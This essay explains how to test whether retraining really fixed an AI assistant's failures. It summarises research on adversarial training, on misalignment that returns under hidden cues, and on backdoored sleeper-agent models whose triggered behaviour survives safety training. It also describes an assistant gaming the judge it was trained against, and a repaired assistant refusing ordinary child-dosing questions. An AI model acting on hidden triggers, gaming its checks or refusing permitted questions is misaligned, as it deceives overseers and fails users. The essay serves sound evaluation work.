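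### A filter that learned the attacks

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to reduce a failure rate to nearly zero. A language model added one sentence to each story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers trained only the classifier.

The researchers began with 166,210 labelled examples and then added attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. GPT-3 paraphrased these to find similar failures, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that still got past the classifier. Finally, contractors made 4,904 rewrites with a tool that suggested replacement words and ranked them by how much they lowered the classifier's score. People then labelled all the added examples, since many turned out not to contain an injury.

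In a test on about 100,000 random continuations, 2.4% were injurious. The original classifier, set to reject a third of all continuations, reduced that rate to about 0.003%, an estimate based on two failures. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, but the test could not have detected a modest improvement, because a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 failures. The gain was clearer against contractors who used the rewriting tool. They had needed about 13 minutes to find a failure of the original classifier, and they found failures half as often after adversarial training.

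The researchers later regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. One of them used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The adversarially trained classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The researchers suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of their own attacks. Contractors had reused simple tactics and had little pressure to find new ones, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites.

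The experiment is weaker evidence about adversarial training of a model that learns its examples well. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, the trained classifier still labelled more than 99% of a withheld set of rewrites as safe, although about two-thirds contained injuries. But the experiment does illustrate how training can change which kinds of failure are most common. The remaining failures more often involved implied injuries than stated ones, so a tester who began a new search from a plainly described injury would have started with the less common kind.

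### Failures that return with a cue

Training can also make a failure disappear from ordinary tests even though it still occurs in certain contexts. The clearest recent evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies.

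The remedy most like adversarial training is to train the model again on good behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When the researchers repeated the questions with a system prompt to write answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure code examples, misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%.

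The further training had removed most of the problem. The remaining 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, with 100 answers to each question from each of three trained models. But that rate is still eight times the medicine pool's original base rate, and a test without the coding format would have found only about one case.

Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start left a much stronger effect. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of those with the coding format. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

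An ordinary embedding would group the fishing failures more easily than the coding ones, which share only a format. If the tester embedded each question and answer without the system prompt, the embedding would omit the instruction that triggered the failure.

The last remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that accounts for the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This is meant to make the model misbehave only when it receives that instruction. But models trained this way on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt merely described them as truth-seeking. In a separate experiment, researchers inoculated a model against a Hitler persona by telling it during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The persona often came back when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. The two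 instructions have opposite meanings but share most of their words, so a search among prompts similar to the training instruction would have had a good chance of finding this trigger.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced how often the original instruction brought out misaligned answers, from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect for a different model.

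Dubiński and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues (2025) with showing that a small amount of benign training can restore a misaligned model, which suggests that the repair spreads widely. By contrast, they describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of agents. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Under some conditions, the behaviour survived further training, including adversarial training.

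In all of the new experiments, the researchers knew what the bad training data looked like and could build the cue from it. A tester usually can't do this, but she can ask the company what the assistant learned from, and she can use a search tool like the one Murray and colleagues built to look for triggers in the style of a prompt. An assistant with no known bad training data may have no hidden trigger of this kind, but failing to find one would not prove that there isn't one.

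### Withholding whole groups of failures

Testers usually hold out a random part of the data to test a trained model. When failures are clustered, this overstates how well the repair worked. Suppose the tester has found all 50 failures in group A and 25 in group B, and holds out 15 at random. On average, ten will come from group A and five from group B, and nearly all of them will closely resemble failures in the training set. The test would show whether training also fixes other failures of the same kinds, as did the experiments by Yun and colleagues in which the attacker matched the training set.

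To learn whether the training helps with kinds of failure it didn't cover, she has to withhold a whole group of failures from it. The company trains one copy of the assistant on group A alone, and she tests that copy on group B. They then repeat the process with another copy and the groups swapped. The copies are used only to estimate how the released version, which should be trained on every known failure, might do on groups that nobody has found. This requires one extra training run per group, which is practical for small amounts of further training but not for a lengthy one.

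Close variants of a question, such as paraphrases and translations, have to stay in the same set as the original, because training on a variant of a withheld question makes the test easy. It also helps if different people or models write the two sets. Otherwise the assistant could pass by recognising the style of the training questions, as the injury classifier may have done.

She should ask both the old and new versions each withheld question several times. If group B's questions get a dangerous answer 60% of the time, asking all 25 again would produce about 15 failures even without any training, and she might wrongly credit the company with removing the other ten. With 20 answers to each question from each version, she could compare, say, 300 failures in 500 answers from the old version with 240 in 500 from the new one, a fall of a fifth, the same as group B's in the invented pool. She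 should compare the versions question by question, because 20 answers to one question are little evidence about the other 24.

If the withheld group improves almost as much as the group used for training, the assistant may have learned something general, such as checking who the patient is before it recommends anything. It may also have started refusing to answer. She can check by asking the new version a few hundred questions on the same subjects, all of which the old version answered safely. If the new version declines to give any dose for a child, group A will have disappeared, but parents with ordinary dosing questions will no longer get answers.

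If the withheld group hardly changes, the repair is narrow. The company will need examples of each kind of failure, and it should expect that any kinds it has not found are still there. The withheld group could even get worse. An assistant that has learned to recommend lower doses might start giving adults too little, a new kind of failure caused by the repair.

### Running the search on the new version

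The old labels describe answers that the assistant no longer gives, so the tester has to build and label a new pool. She can reuse the old questions to compare the two versions directly, but she also needs some recent ones, since people may have begun to use the assistant differently.

Starting from the old seeds would waste much of her time. In the invented pool, she could have to read 300 new answers, covering group A's 50 old questions and the five nearest neighbours of each, and she would find at most two failures. Group B's survivors are better seeds, as are any failures she found when testing the withheld groups. She should also discard the classifier that guided the first search, because it learned to give high scores to answers like those in group A. Yun and colleagues reset their attacker after each round for a similar reason.

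The old failures are still worth a quick check after every round, because later training can undo an earlier repair. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, built this check into training by retraining the attacker and the target in turn, each against a mixture of the other's earlier versions instead of only the latest. They did this partly because a search against an unchanging target can become narrow. In their example, 54.7% of the attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing.

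Once she has new failures, preferably ones found without using similarity, she can repeat the neighbour test. A rate of 17% would show that reading near known failures was still worthwhile, but not how broadly the repair had worked. If the rate were close to zero, she would do better to use her budget on flagged answers, new descriptions and new subjects.

A low rate may also mean that she is using the wrong measure of similarity. She used it to find the first failures and the company trained on them, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones it groups badly. She can recalculate the rate by comparing system prompts as well as questions, or by comparing a model's short descriptions of each exchange. If she compares activations, they have to come from the new version of the model, because training has changed them. If the rate is 17% when she compares subjects and 50% when she compares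 formats, the remaining failures probably share a trigger such as a request for a table, and she can search for more answers in that format. She should first confirm the difference on failures she did not use to choose the measure.

She can also look for a cue directly. She could take the 50 questions whose answers the company repaired and ask each in ten settings, for example in Spanish, after a long conversation, or with a request for a table, which would give her 500 answers. If the dangerous doses reappear in only one setting, the repair depends on context, and she can use those failures to start the next search. If they reappear in none, she has ruled out ten common cues but not others.

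For every new failure, she should record the kind of mistake and its distance from the other failures. Yun and colleagues found that a set of prompts could have a high average cosine distance even when nearly all of them belonged to one category of harm. They therefore added a second distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 for two in different categories. If nine of ten failures concern children's doses and one concerns drug combinations, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ in category, so this second distance averages 0.2, however varied the wording.

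### A random sample that stays out of training

All these tests depend on the tester's ideas about where failures might be. To check the repair without relying on those ideas, she can set aside a random sample of the questions people actually ask. She must do this before the first round, and the company must never train on the sample. Comparing how often the two versions of the assistant fail on these questions should then show how the repair changed the failure rate in ordinary use.

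She would need to read about 75,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the base rate from 0.05% to 0.0225%.

A judge lets her compare the two versions without reading every answer. Suppose she uses all 200,000 questions in the invented pool, and the company has seen only the ones it trained on. The judge, which catches 90% of failures, flagged about 290 of the old version's answers and would flag about 240 of the new version's. If she read all 530, she could expect to confirm 90 failures in the old version and about 40 in the new one, a difference too large to be due to chance. To measure how the repair affects questions outside the training set, she would then subtract group A's training questions from both counts.

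The company should not have used the same judge to train the assistant. If it did, the assistant may have learned to give answers that this judge accepts, and the flags would disappear even if the assistant were still dangerous.

Even an independent judge may do worse on the new version if training has changed the kind of failure that remains. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the old failures but only 60% of the 45 survivors, because they are subtler. The tester would confirm 27 failures, assume these were 90% of the total, and conclude that 30 remained. She can check for this by running the judge on failures of the new version that she found in other ways, such as the survivors in group B.

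The sample may also reveal kinds of failure the tester has not seen before. If the old version answered the same questions safely many times, training probably caused them. If it failed on them too, the first search missed them. In either case, the company should fix the failures, even though the sample will then no longer provide a clean test, and the tester should draw a new random sample for the next round.
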